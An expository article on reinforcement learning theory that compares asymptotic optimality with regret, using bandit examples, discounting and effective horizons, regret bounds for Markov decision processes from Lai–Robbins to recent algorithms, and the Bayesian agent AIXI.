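# Asymptotic optimality and worst-case regret as standards for reinforcement learning agents

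## Two ways to say that a learning agent is optimal

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn to act by trial and error, with a numerical reward as the only sign of how well they are doing. If an agent knows how its surroundings respond to every action, it is optimal if it takes the actions with the highest expected reward, which it can find by computation. An agent that starts without this knowledge has to try things out, and some of the trials will be mistakes. A definition of "optimal" for learning agents therefore has to allow for mistakes made while learning, and there are two main candidates.

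An agent is asymptotically optimal if the gap between the reward it can expect from now on and the most that a fully informed agent could expect from the same position shrinks to zero over time. Regret is the total reward the agent has lost since the first step, compared with a policy chosen with full knowledge of the environment. A good learner's regret grows more slowly than linearly with time.

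For small and well-understood families of environments, researchers usually measure losses by regret or by sample complexity, the number of steps on which the agent falls clearly short of the optimum. In *Theory of general reinforcement learning*, Lattimore asks how to measure loss when the family is large enough to include any challenge an agent might reasonably face. Asymptotic optimality is one answer, but the same behaviour can be good by this standard and bad by regret, or the reverse.

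### The agent, its history and its environment

At each step t, the agent chooses an action a_t and then receives an observation o_t and a reward r_t from the environment. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot whose actions move motors and send data over a network, and whose observations come from cameras and other sensors. A human supervisor or a built-in check supplies the robot's reward. The history is the sequence of all actions, observations and rewards so far.

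A policy is a rule for choosing an action given the history. A deterministic policy picks one action for each history, while a stochastic policy assigns a probability to each action and samples from them. An environment is a rule that takes the history and the latest action and gives probabilities for the next observation and reward. These probabilities can depend on events any distance back in the history. Much of the literature assumes a Markov decision process, in which they depend only on the latest observation and action. The general theory also allows environments such as a slot machine that starts paying only after someone has pulled its lever a hundred times in a row.

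The agent must be prepared for any environment in a class that contains the true one. The class may be infinite but must be countable; a typical choice is the set of all environments that a computer program can simulate. There are finitely many actions and observations, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Together with the discounting described below, these conditions ensure that every environment in the class has an optimal policy, so the agent's only difficulty is that it does not know which environment it is in.

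The simplest environment is a bandit, named after the one-armed slot machine, where the reward depends only on the current action. Suppose a bandit has two arms, and arm A always gives a reward of 1 while arm B always gives 0. A policy pulls arm B at every step that is a power of two (1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on) and arm A at all other steps. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) uses this case to show how the two standards differ. An agent that cannot rule out that arm B will start giving rewards one day has a reason to go back and test it at longer and longer intervals, even though this looks foolish in such a simple environment.

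### Discounting, value and the effective horizon

Comparing two infinite futures requires a finite value for each, but the sum of rewards usually diverges. Fixing a lifespan of m steps and then letting m grow does not always solve the problem. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, showed this with an agent that can collect a reward only once, at a step k of its choice, and receives (k − 1)/k. With a lifespan of m steps, the agent does best to wait until step m. As m grows without bound, the best policy becomes waiting forever, which earns nothing.

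The usual remedy is a discount function, a list of non-negative weights γ_1, γ_2, γ_3, … with a finite sum. The reward of step k counts with weight γ_k, and it keeps that weight whatever the step from which the agent looks at it, so the agent has no cause to change its plans merely because time has passed. Write Γ_t for the weight that remains from step t onwards, γ_t + γ_{t+1} + γ_{t+2} + …. The value of a policy π in an environment μ, given a history h that ends just before step t, is

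V^π_μ(h) = (1/Γ_t) · E[ γ_t r_t + γ_{t+1} r_{t+1} + γ_{t+2} r_{t+2} + … ],

where E is the expectation when π continues from h in μ. The optimal value V*_μ(h) is the highest value that any policy can reach from that same history.

Dividing by Γ_t keeps values between 0 and 1 at every age. Without this division, every agent would count as optimal under a definition based on limits. No policy can collect more than Γ_t in weighted reward from step t on, and Γ_t shrinks to zero, so the difference in value between any two policies would also shrink to zero, however badly one of them behaved. With weights 0.99^t, for example, the remaining weight is 99 at step 1 and about 0.004 at step 1,000. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) point out in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* that normalisation keeps values comparable in the limit. It does not change which policy is best.

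How far ahead an agent looks depends on how quickly the weights fall. The effective horizon measures this:

H_t(ε) = the smallest k for which Γ_{t+k}/Γ_t ≤ ε.

The horizon H_t(ε) is the number of steps after time t that hold all but a fraction ε of the remaining discount weight. Two policies that act alike for the next H_t(ε) steps have values within ε of each other, so later actions have little effect on the value. With ε = 0.01, three discount functions show how differently the horizon can behave.

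With geometric weights γ^t, the ratio Γ_{t+k}/Γ_t is γ^k, which does not depend on t. For γ = 0.99, the ratio first falls to 0.01 or below at k = 459, whatever the agent's age. Kim and Lee (2026) work mainly with geometric weights in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, so they write the horizon without reference to time.

With weights exp(−√t)/√t, the remaining weight is close to 2·exp(−√t). The fraction of this weight left after k more steps falls to ε when √(t+k) − √t equals c = ln(1/ε), so k is about 2c√t + c². At t = 10,000, with c = 4.6, k is roughly 940 steps. Leike's thesis and the paper by Leike and colleagues both omit the factor 2 from the term 2c√t, which would give about 480. The error doesn't affect their argument, which only needs the horizon to grow without bound and more slowly than t.

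With weights 1/(t(t+1)), the remaining weight is exactly 1/t. The ratio is t/(t+k), and it reaches 0.01 at k = 99t.

| Weights | Horizon at t = 100 | at t = 10,000 | at t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99^t | 459 | 459 | 459 |
| exp(−√t)/√t | about 113 | about 940 | about 9,200 |
| 1/(t(t+1)) | 9,900 | 990,000 | 99,000,000 |

Geometric weights are the common choice, but they fix the agent's time scale at about 1/(1 − γ) steps, which *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* calls arbitrary. A fixed scale can also be too short for the task. In Hutter's example, a horizon of five moves is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. Weights like 1/(t(t+1)) avoid fixing a time scale, because the horizon grows with the agent's age. If the horizon is defined to cover half the remaining weight instead of 99 per cent, it equals the agent's age exactly. Hutter likens this to people, who at the age of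 k years seldom plan for more than the next k. A further reason Lattimore and Hutter allowed general weights is that the existence of an asymptotically optimal agent depends on how the horizon grows.

### The value gap and regret

Asymptotic optimality is a condition on the value gap. For a policy π in an environment μ, the gap at step t is

V*_μ(h) − V^π_μ(h),

where h is the history that π itself has produced before step t. The regret of π after m steps is

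R_m(π, μ) = max over π′ of E_π′[r_1 + … + r_m] − E_π[r_1 + … + r_m],

where both expectations are in μ and π′ ranges over all policies, including those built with full knowledge of μ. Worst-case regret at m is the largest R_m(π, μ) over all environments μ in the class. Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than m, so that the loss per step goes to zero.

In the two-armed bandit the best policy earns 1 at every step, so regret is the number of pulls of arm B. In the first 1,000 steps the agent pulls arm B ten times, at the powers of two from 1 to 512, so its regret is 10. After a million steps its regret is 20, so the agent does very well by this standard.

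The value gap, by contrast, has no limit. Under geometric discounting, a pull of arm B at step s lowers the agent's value at step t ≤ s by (1 − γ)·γ^(s−t). The agent pulls arm B at every power of two, so the gap at those steps is at least 1 − γ. With γ = 0.9, the gap at step 300 is less than a billionth, because the next bad pull is 212 steps away. It rises to 0.035 ten steps before the pull at step 512, reaches 0.1 at step 512, and is almost zero one step later. The gap averages only 0.007 over the first 1,000 steps, but it returns to at least 0.1 at every power of two.

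One of several reasons the two definitions disagree here is that they start the comparison at different points. The value gap compares the agent with the best policy from the agent's present history, which leaves out rewards already lost, whereas regret compares it with a policy that was right from step 1 and so includes the ten lost rewards. This difference is harmless in a bandit, where every arm remains available, but severe in an environment with a trap, a situation with low future reward that no later action can undo. Once the agent is in a trap, even the best policy can do no better, so the value gap is zero.

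Lattimore and Hutter deliberately evaluate the gap on the history that the policy has produced. They contrast this with the self-optimising property, an older and much stronger condition that requires the gap to close on every infinite history, including those the agent would never produce.

The two standards also weight time differently, because values are discounted and regret is not. An agent can therefore have a value gap of zero at every step while its regret grows without bound, even in an environment without traps. Suppose that time is divided into rounds of two steps, and that at the start of each round the agent chooses between a steady plan, which gives rewards of 0.4 and then 0.4, and a delayed plan, which gives 0 and then 1. With a geometric discount factor of 0.5, the steady plan has a value of 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 and the delayed plan 0.5, so the policy with the highest value always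 chooses the steady plan. It receives 0.8 per round when it could have received 1, so its regret after 1,000 steps is 100. A theorem that derives sublinear regret from asymptotic optimality has to exclude such cases, usually by assuming recoverability, which means that the value lost by switching late to the optimal policy tends to zero.

Hutter had already examined the same mismatch for plain reward sequences by comparing the average reward since step 1 with the discounted value of future rewards. For the rewards 1, 0, 1, 0, …, the average converges to 1/2, while the geometrically discounted value alternates between 1/(1 + γ) and γ/(1 + γ). Conversely, if each run of ones or zeros is twice as long as the last, the average keeps swinging between 1/3 and 2/3, but the value converges under a discount function whose horizon grows fast enough to cover many runs at once. Hutter proved that the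 two limits are equal whenever both exist.

The choice of weights matters just as much for the bandit. The height of each spike in the value gap is, roughly, the share of the remaining weight that falls on one step. Under geometric discounting that share is 1 − γ at every age. With weights exp(−√t)/√t it is about 1/(2√t), and the gap at step 512 is near 0.02; with weights 1/(t(t+1)) it is near 0.003. In both cases the spikes shrink to nothing. So the same pulls, in the same bandit, fail to converge for an agent with a fixed horizon and converge fully for an agent whose horizon keeps growing. Far-sightedness makes single mistakes cheap. (It also makes thorough exploration long, which is a cost that a bandit does not bring out.)

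Asymptotic optimality is also a statement only about the limit, so it puts no bound on what happens in the first billion steps. Regret has a definite value at each m, and for well-behaved classes an explicit formula can bound it. The contrast is weaker when the claim is only that regret is sublinear, because that is also a statement about a limit. Leike and colleagues prove sublinear regret without a rate, and they think concrete rates are likely impossible for classes as large as theirs.

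Finally, asymptotic optimality requires the gap to close in every environment of the class, but the time this takes can differ between environments. Worst-case regret is the agent's largest regret in any environment of the class after a fixed number of steps. A variant of the bandit shows why this difference matters. Arm A always gives a reward of 1/2, and arm B gives 0 before some step k and 1 from step k on, with one environment in the class for each k. The agent tests arm B at the powers of two and stays with it once it gives a reward of 1. In each environment the agent eventually switches to arm B and loses nothing afterwards, so its regret stops growing. But if arm B improves at step 513, just after a test, the agent doesn't notice until step 1,024. By then its regret is 260.5, about a quarter of the steps taken. There is a similar environment for every power of two, so the agent's worst-case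 regret is linear even though its regret in each environment is sublinear.

Researchers sometimes conflate these two claims. Leike and colleagues announce a result on "worst-case regret", but their theorem applies to each environment separately and gives no bound that holds across the class.

### What it means for the gap to vanish

In the two-armed bandit with pulls at fixed times, nothing is random, so the value gap is an ordinary sequence of numbers. In general, the policy, the environment or both involve chance, which makes the history and the gap at each step random. A sequence of random variables can converge to zero in more than one sense, and Leike classifies the kinds of asymptotic optimality by the sense of convergence they require.

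Convergence with probability 1 is the most demanding kind. The gap must go to zero along every history, except for a set of histories with total probability zero. A policy that achieves this in every environment of the class is strongly asymptotically optimal. The term comes from Lattimore and Hutter, who considered deterministic environments, where an ordinary limit suffices. Kim and Lee use a more lenient version, strong asymptotic ε-optimality, which requires that the limit superior of the gap be at most ε with probability 1. The gap may still exceed ε, but any excess must shrink to zero. In the original bandit, with γ = 0.9, the powers-of-two policy meets this condition for ε = 0.1 and for no smaller ε.

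Asymptotic optimality in mean requires only convergence in mean, which means that the expected value gap goes to zero. Convergence in probability requires that, for each ε > 0, the probability of a gap above ε go to zero. The two conditions are equivalent here because the gap lies between 0 and 1. The expected gap is at most ε plus the probability that the gap exceeds ε, so convergence in probability implies convergence in mean. Conversely, by Markov's inequality, the probability that the gap exceeds ε is at most the expected gap divided by ε. Leike relates this condition to "probably approximately correct" learning, where the agent must be within ε of the optimum with probability at least 1 − δ. Such results normally also bound the time needed, which asymptotic optimality in mean does not.

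Convergence in mean can hold while convergence with probability 1 fails. To see how, consider again the arms that pay 1 and 0, with geometric discounting, and an agent that tosses coins to choose between them. Suppose first that at each step t it pulls arm B with probability 1/t, independently of the other steps. The sum of 1/t diverges, so with probability 1 the agent pulls arm B infinitely often. But the gap at step t is never more than 1/t, because the value at a given history averages over the agent's future coin tosses. This policy therefore converges in the strong sense in this bandit, even though the agent never stops pulling arm B.

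Now suppose the agent makes its mistakes in pairs. With probability 1/t it pulls arm B, and it then always pulls B a second time. Between the two pulls, the gap is at least 1 − γ. This happens infinitely often with probability 1, so the gap does not converge along the individual history. At any given late step, however, the agent is very unlikely to be in the middle of a pair, so the expected gap goes to zero. The gap keeps returning to at least 1 − γ because the agent is committed to the second pull. A future mistake lowers the value in proportion to its probability, and after the first pull that probability is 1.

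The last kind of convergence uses the Cesàro average, which is the mean of the gap over steps 1 to t. A policy is weakly asymptotically optimal if this average goes to zero with probability 1 in every environment of the class. The gap can still be large infinitely often, as long as the fraction of steps with large gaps goes to zero. In the original bandit, the powers-of-two policy satisfies this condition but none of the others. Because nothing is random there, convergence with probability 1, in mean and in probability are all equivalent to ordinary convergence, and the spikes keep the gap from converging to zero.

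Lattimore and Hutter concede that the definition of weak asymptotic optimality looks somewhat arbitrary. They note that it could require the number of serious errors in n steps to grow more slowly than log n, rather than just more slowly than n. The powers-of-two policy would narrowly fail that stricter test because its errors grow in proportion to log n. They chose the weakest version that still made sense to them, but even that proved too strong for some discount functions.

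Strong asymptotic optimality implies both of the weaker kinds. Asymptotic optimality in mean and weak asymptotic optimality both allow infinitely many bad mistakes, but, as Leike and colleagues explain, neither implies the other. The powers-of-two policy converges on average but not in mean. For an example of the reverse, suppose that at each time step 2^n the agent chooses, with probability 1/n, to play arm B until the next power of two. The probability of a bad stretch goes to zero, and so does the expected gap. But the sum of 1/n diverges, so with probability 1 there are infinitely many bad stretches. Each is as long as all the time before it, so the average gap is about 1/2 or more when it ends.

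Regret is an expectation, so here it behaves like convergence in mean. After about a million steps, the block policy's regret is about 6 per cent of the steps taken, and that share keeps falling. Yet on almost every individual history, the agent will repeatedly reach points at which it has wasted half of its steps so far.

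## Regret in bandits and Markov decision processes, from 1952

Regret comes from the statistics of experiments. Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, pointed out that statistical theory had until recently covered only experiments whose size and composition are fixed beforehand. This was partly because people consulted a statistician, if at all, only when the experiment was over, and partly because anything other than a fixed number of independent observations is hard to analyse. In a sequential design, each result can influence what to try next. If the trials are medical treatments, the order also matters to the patients, because someone receives the worse treatment while the doctor is still finding out which one it is.

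Robbins proposed a simple rule for two arms, A and B, with unknown mean rewards. The agent pulls the arm with the higher average reward so far, except at predetermined, increasingly rare steps when it pulls A or B regardless of the averages. The agent therefore pulls both arms infinitely often, so their averages converge to the true means. Since the forced pulls take up a vanishing share of the steps, the agent's average reward converges to the mean of the better arm. (The powers-of-two policy is the same idea in a bandit without noise.) In its memoir of Robbins, the National Academy of Sciences (2024) calls this rule asymptotically optimal. The rule guarantees that regret grows sublinearly, but it gives no more precise rate. It also leaves open how rare the forced pulls should be, which matters because too many waste reward and too few leave the averages unreliable.

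### The least a learner can lose on a given bandit

Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, asked how to sample from k populations, such as treatments or manufacturing processes, to maximize the expected sum of the results in the long run. Their answer gives the growth rate of regret, including the constant factor.

A learner that always pulls arm A has no regret at all if A happens to be the better arm, so a useful lower bound has to exclude lucky guesses. The usual way is to consider only consistent learners, whose regret in every bandit of the class grows more slowly than any power T^η with η > 0, where T is the number of steps. For arms that pay either 0 or 1, the regret of a consistent learner is at least

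(sum over the worse arms of Δ_a / KL_a) · log T,

up to terms that grow more slowly than log T. Here Δ_a is the difference between the best mean and the mean of arm a. KL_a is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the rewards of arm a and those of the best arm, which measures how much evidence one pull of arm a gives, on average, against the hypothesis that a is as good as the best. All logarithms are natural.

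To see where the logarithm comes from, suppose that arm A has mean 0.6, arm B has mean 0.4, and the learner pulls B only n times in T steps. The same learner must also do well in a second bandit, where A is unchanged but B has a mean slightly above 0.6. Pulling B only n times there gives regret proportional to T, so a consistent learner can do this with a probability of at most roughly 1/T. A typical sequence of n rewards from B is about e^(n·KL) times as likely in the first bandit as in the second, so the probability that the learner stops at n pulls in the first bandit is at most roughly e^(n·KL)/T. This is negligible until n reaches about (log T)/KL, so the learner has to pull B about that often.

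For these two arms,

KL = 0.4·log(0.4/0.6) + 0.6·log(0.6/0.4) = 0.2·log 1.5 ≈ 0.081,

and the constant is 0.2/0.081, or about 2.5. At T = 1,000,000 the logarithm is 13.8. The learner must pull arm B about 170 times, at a cost of 0.2 each, which makes a regret of about 34. Doubling the number of steps adds less than 2.

Lai and Robbins also constructed learners that attain the bound. Two years later, Lai's *Adaptive Treatment Allocation and the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* (1987) gave simpler rules based on upper confidence bounds. Under these rules, the learner adds a margin for uncertainty to each arm's average reward and pulls the arm with the highest total. An arm with few pulls has a wide margin, so the learner returns to it without a forced exploration schedule.

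### The largest loss over all bandits

The figure of 34 depends on the means 0.6 and 0.4, which the learner does not know. A guarantee that holds for every bandit with K arms must be much weaker. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) cites earlier results that bound worst-case regret above by order √(KT), up to logarithms, and below by the same order.

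A rough calculation gives the same rate. Suppose that all arms have mean 1/2 except one, whose mean is 1/2 + ε. Telling the good arm from any other takes about 1/ε² pulls, so finding it among K arms takes about K/ε². The learner finds the good arm quickly if ε is large, and loses little by missing it if ε is tiny. The worst case lies in between, at ε = √(K/T), where the search takes about all T steps of the run and the learner loses up to ε·T = √(KT). With ten arms and a million steps, √(KT) is about 3,160, and the hardest bandits are those whose best arm is better by only about 0.003.

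With two arms and a million steps, √(KT) is about 1,400, against 34 for the pair above. The two bounds are consistent because they take their limits in a different order. The instance-dependent bound fixes the bandit and lets T grow, whereas the worst-case bound fixes T and takes the bandit with the largest regret at that T. For means of 0.501 and 0.499, the Lai–Robbins constant is 250, which multiplied by log T gives about 3,450 at a million steps. But regret cannot exceed 2,000 in that time, even if the learner pulls the worse arm at every step. The logarithmic formula is correct for this bandit too, but a million steps are too few for it to apply.

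### From arms to states

Researchers call the latest observation in a Markov decision process its state and write S for the number of states and A for the number of actions. Pesquerel and Maillard note in *IMED-RL* (2022) that a process with a single state is a bandit. With more states, a mistake can reduce more than one reward, because it may take the agent to a state from which it needs time to return.

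Jaksch and colleagues introduced the diameter D to measure that time. For each pair of states, some policy gets from one to the other in the fewest steps on average, and D is the largest of these averages. In a corridor of ten rooms, where the agent can step left or right, the diameter is 9. If each step succeeds only half the time and otherwise leaves the agent where it is, the diameter is 18. A process with finite diameter is called communicating.

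They define regret as T times the best long-run average reward, minus the reward the learner has collected. Comparing with the best policy for exactly T steps instead would change the regret only by an amount of order D, which does not grow with T.

Their algorithm, UCRL2, applies the idea of the upper confidence bound to whole environments. It keeps the set of all decision processes that are statistically plausible given the data, picks the one with the highest achievable average reward, and follows a nearly optimal policy for it. It plans afresh whenever the number of times it has taken some action in some state has doubled. With probability at least 1 − δ, its regret is at most

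34·DS√(AT·log(T/δ)).

Jaksch and colleagues also proved that for every algorithm there is a process with S states, A actions and diameter D in which the expected regret after T steps is at least 0.015·√(DSAT). This result holds when S and A are at least 10, D is at least 20·log_A S and T is at least DSA.

The lower bound resembles √(KT), with the SA state-action pairs in the role of the arms and D accounting for the time it takes to reach a better state. Auer, Ortner and Jaksch, in the 2008 conference version of *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, explain why D also appears in the upper bound. If the best total reward from state s₁ exceeded that from s₀ by more than D, an agent in s₀ could move to s₁, give up at most D in reward on the way, and do better than the supposed best from s₀. State values therefore differ by at most D, and an error in the estimated transition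 probabilities adds at most about D times its size to the regret. After n visits to a pair, that error is about √(S/n), because the learner has to estimate the probabilities of S possible next states. Summed over the visits, the errors for one pair come to about √(S·n). With T steps spread evenly over SA pairs, the total is about S√(AT), and multiplying by D gives the upper bound.

Apart from constants and logarithms, the two bounds differ by a factor of √(DS). The constants also matter. With ten states, ten actions and a diameter of 20, no algorithm can guarantee an expected regret below about 670 after a million steps. The upper bound for UCRL2, with δ = 0.05, is about 88 million, although regret over a million steps cannot exceed a million. The UCRL2 bound falls below the trivial bound T only after about 12 billion steps.

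### Closing the gap

Later work replaced the diameter D with the span of the optimal bias. The bias of a state is the extra total reward an optimal agent gets by starting there, and the span is the largest difference in bias between two states. The span is never larger than D and can be far smaller. For instance, if all rewards lie between 0.5 and 0.6, a detour of D steps loses at most 0.1·D in reward, so the span is at most a tenth of the diameter. The span can also be finite when the diameter is infinite, as in a process where the agent cannot return to some states after leaving them.

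*Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (Boone and Zhang, 2024) presents PMEVI-DT, the first algorithm to combine three properties. Its regret is of order √(span·SAT) up to logarithms, which matches the refined lower bound; it runs with a feasible amount of computation; and it requires no prior knowledge of the span. It estimates the bias from the data and limits the optimistic search to processes whose bias is compatible with the estimate. But its regret also includes a term that grows like T^(9/20), multiplied by such large powers of S and A that the optimal rate appears only when T exceeds span^10·S^40·A^20.

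*Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (Zamir, Zurek and Chen, 2026) contains the newest result, which improves on this point. Its algorithm, FOCUS, reaches the optimal rate once T exceeds span²·S³A, again without knowing the span. The table shows how the gap changed from UCRL2 to FOCUS. The last column gives values for S, A and the span all equal to 10, ignoring constants and logarithms.

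| Algorithm | Regret | Must know the span | Feasible to compute | Steps before the optimal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCRL2 (2008) | DS√(AT) | no | yes | never |
| REGAL (2009) | span·S√(AT) | yes | no | never |
| SCAL (2018) | span·S√(AT) | yes | yes | never |
| EBF (2019) | √(span·SAT) | yes | no | 10^18 |
| PMEVI-DT (2024) | √(span·SAT) | no | yes | 10^70 |
| FOCUS (2026) | √(span·SAT) | no | yes | 10^6 |

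The gap in the leading term has closed, up to logarithms, and the remaining gap concerns the start of learning. Zamir and colleagues prove that any algorithm without advance knowledge of the span has an additional regret term of order at least span²·SA, while the term for their own algorithm is span²·S³A. An algorithm that knows the span can reduce this term to span·S²A, so not knowing the span can increase regret.

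Zamir and colleagues use discounting to bound undiscounted regret. For a discount factor γ, the γ-regret compares each reward with the normalised optimal value of the learner's current state. If the span is finite and the best average reward is the same from every state, ordinary regret is at most the γ-regret plus (1 − γ)·T times the span of the discounted values. They set γ = 1 − 1/T, which reduces the extra term to a single span. A discounted criterion can therefore control undiscounted regret if its horizon is about as long as the run.

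When rewards are random and unknown, the span needs a floor of 1 in every formula that contains it. A bandit has only one state, so its span is zero, yet learning which arm is best still incurs regret. *Finite Constant Frontiers and Auditable Regret Certificates for Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that, in communicating processes generally, the bias can be constant while the process still contains a bandit problem with regret of order √(SAT). FOCUS assumes the reward of each state and action is known, so only the transitions have to be learned.

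### Two meanings of "asymptotically optimal"

In the bandit literature, an algorithm is asymptotically optimal if its regret matches the Lai–Robbins bound, including the constant, so that it differs from the best possible regret only by terms smaller than log T. In the theory of general environments, the term means that the value gap goes to zero. Neither property implies the other, even for the bandit whose arms have means 0.6 and 0.4, with geometric discounting.

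An algorithm that matches the Lai–Robbins constant in every two-armed bandit can be modified to pull arm B at steps 2^1, 2^4, 2^9, 2^16 and so on, whatever it has learned. This adds four pulls in a million steps, and the number of added pulls grows like √(log T), too slowly to affect the constant, so the algorithm is still asymptotically optimal in the bandit sense. But at each of those steps its value is at least 0.2·(1 − γ) below optimal, so the value gap does not converge, even in mean.

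Conversely, an agent can be asymptotically optimal but have much more regret than necessary. Consider an agent that, at step t, pulls the arm with the lower average reward so far with probability 1/√t, and the other arm otherwise. It samples both arms infinitely often, so its estimates converge and the probability of a wrong pull within any fixed horizon goes to zero. The value gap therefore vanishes with probability 1. Yet the agent makes about 2,000 exploratory pulls in a million steps, which gives it a regret of about 400 when 34 is achievable, and the ratio between the two grows with time.

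Research on asymptotic optimality in the bandit sense is still active, because extending the Lai–Robbins constant to decision processes proved difficult. Jaksch and colleagues had a logarithmic bound for UCRL2, but its leading constant of 34²·D²S²A/g, where g is the gap in average reward between the best and second-best policies, is far from the best possible. For a long time, exact constants were known almost only for ergodic processes, in which every policy eventually visits every state and so gathers information about all of them.

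Boone and Maillard (2025), in *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes*, settled the lower bound for the communicating case. Every consistent learner in a process M has regret of at least K(M)·log T, up to smaller terms. K(M) is the minimum, under two constraints, of the total loss Σ μ(s,a)·Δ(s,a), where μ(s,a) is the number of visits to a state-action pair, as a multiple of log T, and Δ(s,a) is the long-run reward lost by taking action a once in state s and playing optimally afterwards. The first constraint is that the learner must enter each state as often as it leaves, because it can only reach states through the process's transitions. The second is that the visits must provide enough evidence to reject every confusing alternative, which is a process that matches M wherever optimal play keeps returning but shares no optimal policy with it. In a two-armed bandit,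 the first constraint always holds and the second becomes μ(B)·KL ≥ 1, where B is the worse arm, so K(M) is Δ/KL, the constant of Lai and Robbins.

The learner also has to keep returning to every region where optimal play is possible, more than log T times. In a bandit with a single best arm, a good learner meets this requirement automatically because it pulls that arm nearly all the time. In a process with two equally good regions far apart, the learner cannot settle in one of them. Boone and Maillard call this requirement co-exploration. They also prove that, under standard assumptions, computing the bound is harder than solving NP-complete problems.

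*Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (Boone, 2025) gives a single algorithm that attains K(M)·log T regret in every communicating process. Because K is discontinuous, two almost identical processes can have very different constants, so computing K for an estimate of the process can give the wrong value even when the estimate is close. The algorithm therefore smooths the problem before solving it. This settles the leading term in theory, but the constant is so hard to compute that it is of limited use as a practical guide.

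Whether a learner can achieve logarithmic regret depends on what it may assume. In *Learning in Markovian bandits with non-observable states and constrained decision epochs* (2026), the arms have internal states that the learner cannot see. Over the class of all such problems, the regret of a consistent algorithm must grow faster than log T. If the learner is given a bound on the span of the arms' biases, an algorithm can achieve regret of order log T in each problem and of order √(T·log T) in the worst case.

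### Heaven and hell

Jaksch and colleagues remark that a finite diameter seems necessary for any interesting bound on regret against an optimal policy. Hutter's heaven-and-hell example is a pair of environments without a finite diameter, each with two actions, a and b. In the first environment, taking a at step 1 leads to heaven, where the reward is 1 at every step, including the first, whatever the agent does later. Taking b leads to hell, where the reward is always 0. The second environment swaps the two actions.

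Let π be any policy, and let p be the probability that it takes a at step 1. The agent has seen nothing yet, so p is the same in both environments. An informed policy collects m rewards in m steps. In the first environment π collects p·m on average, which gives

R_m(π, first) = (1 − p)·m,

and in the second it collects (1 − p)·m, which gives

R_m(π, second) = p·m.

The two regrets add up to m, so the larger is at least m/2, and worst-case regret is linear in m for every policy. Tossing a fair coin gives a worst-case regret of exactly m/2, while every deterministic policy has a regret of m in one of the two environments.

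From step 2 on, every continuation of the history earns the same rewards, so the value gap is zero in both environments for every policy and every discount function. Every policy is therefore strongly asymptotically optimal in this class, including one that goes to hell with certainty, even though no policy can meet the regret standard.

The γ-regret agrees with the value gap in this case. A wrong first action adds 1 to the regret at step 1 and nothing afterwards, because from then on the comparison also starts from hell. The γ-regret can therefore be sublinear without any assumption that the agent can recover from its mistakes. Jaksch and colleagues had already warned against measuring losses along the learner's own path. With a discount factor of 0, an agent that always takes the highest immediate reward has no regret of this kind, even if it never reaches the states with the best rewards.

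Suppose that at each step in hell the agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of returning to the start, where it can choose again, and that heaven also has an exit, which a sensible agent never uses. The process is now communicating, with a diameter of about 1,000. A wrong first choice loses the agent about 1,000 steps' rewards on average, which is 0.1 per cent of a million steps. But if the class contains such pairs of environments for every chance of escape, however small, then for any m some of them will almost certainly keep an agent that chooses wrongly in hell for all m steps, and worst-case regret is again about m/2. Each environment has a finite diameter, but no single bound holds for the whole class. Leike and colleagues use recoverability to exclude irreversible mistakes in each environment separately, and more recent work on regret lets the agent consult a helper before it acts.

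## Why no deterministic policy can converge fully, 2000 to 2011

Regret bounds for bandits and decision processes rely on arms having fixed means and states recurring, so that what the agent learned earlier stays useful. In 2000 Hutter proposed AIXI, an agent for environments without such structure. It assumes only that some computer program could simulate its surroundings.

AIXI is a Bayesian agent. It starts with a positive prior weight w_ν for every computable environment ν, and the weights add up to at most 1. A typical choice is 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates ν, so simple environments get more weight. After a history h, Bayes' rule gives ν the weight

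w_ν(h) = w_ν · ν(h)/ξ(h).

Here ν(h) is the probability that ν assigns to the observations and rewards in h, given the actions. The mixture ξ(h) is the weighted sum of these probabilities over all environments. AIXI takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward under ξ. No program can compute AIXI exactly, so it is a theoretical ideal. Its policy is deterministic except for ties between equally good actions.

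The weights also determine how much AIXI explores. It tries an unfamiliar action only if it expects to gain more from what it might discover than it expects to lose in reward. As Lattimore and Hutter remark, people normally assume Bayesian agents handle this trade-off in a principled way.

### The self-optimising property

*Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (Hutter, 2002) gave the first general convergence result for such agents. A policy is self-optimising in a class of environments if its value gap goes to zero with probability 1 in every environment in the class, whatever actions the agent took in the past. Hutter proved that if some policy is self-optimising in a class, then so is the Bayesian agent that gives every environment in the class a positive weight.

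The proof compares the Bayesian agent with a self-optimising policy π. After any history h, with μ as the true environment,

w_μ(h) · (Bayesian agent's gap in μ)
≤ Σ_ν w_ν(h) · (Bayesian agent's gap in ν)
≤ Σ_ν w_ν(h) · (π's gap in ν).

The first inequality holds because no gap is negative. The second holds because the Bayesian agent maximises the weighted average of values, and therefore minimises the weighted average of gaps. The last line goes to zero because π is self-optimising. We still need to show that w_μ(h), the weight of the true environment, does not go to zero. Under μ, the expected value of the ratio ξ(h)/μ(h) never increases from one step to the next. A non-negative quantity with this property converges to a finite limit with probability 1, so w_μ(h) stays above some positive number.

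A similar argument works for regret. If some policy has a worst-case regret of at most Δ(m) after m steps, a Bayesian agent that plans for exactly m steps has a regret of at most Δ(m)/w_μ in an environment μ with prior weight w_μ. With ten environments of equal weight, its regret is at most ten times the bound for the other policy. So the Bayesian agent does well under both standards if success is possible, but the theorem does not show when it is possible.

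Hutter showed that a policy can converge to the optimal value in Markov decision processes where some policy visits every state infinitely often, provided that the ratio of successive discount weights, γ_{k+1}/γ_k, goes to 1, which makes the effective horizon grow without bound. At any step, the policy can ignore everything it has seen, act at random for a while, estimate the transition probabilities and then follow the best policy for that estimate. As the horizon grows, the random phase can get longer and still take up a vanishing share of the remaining discount weight.

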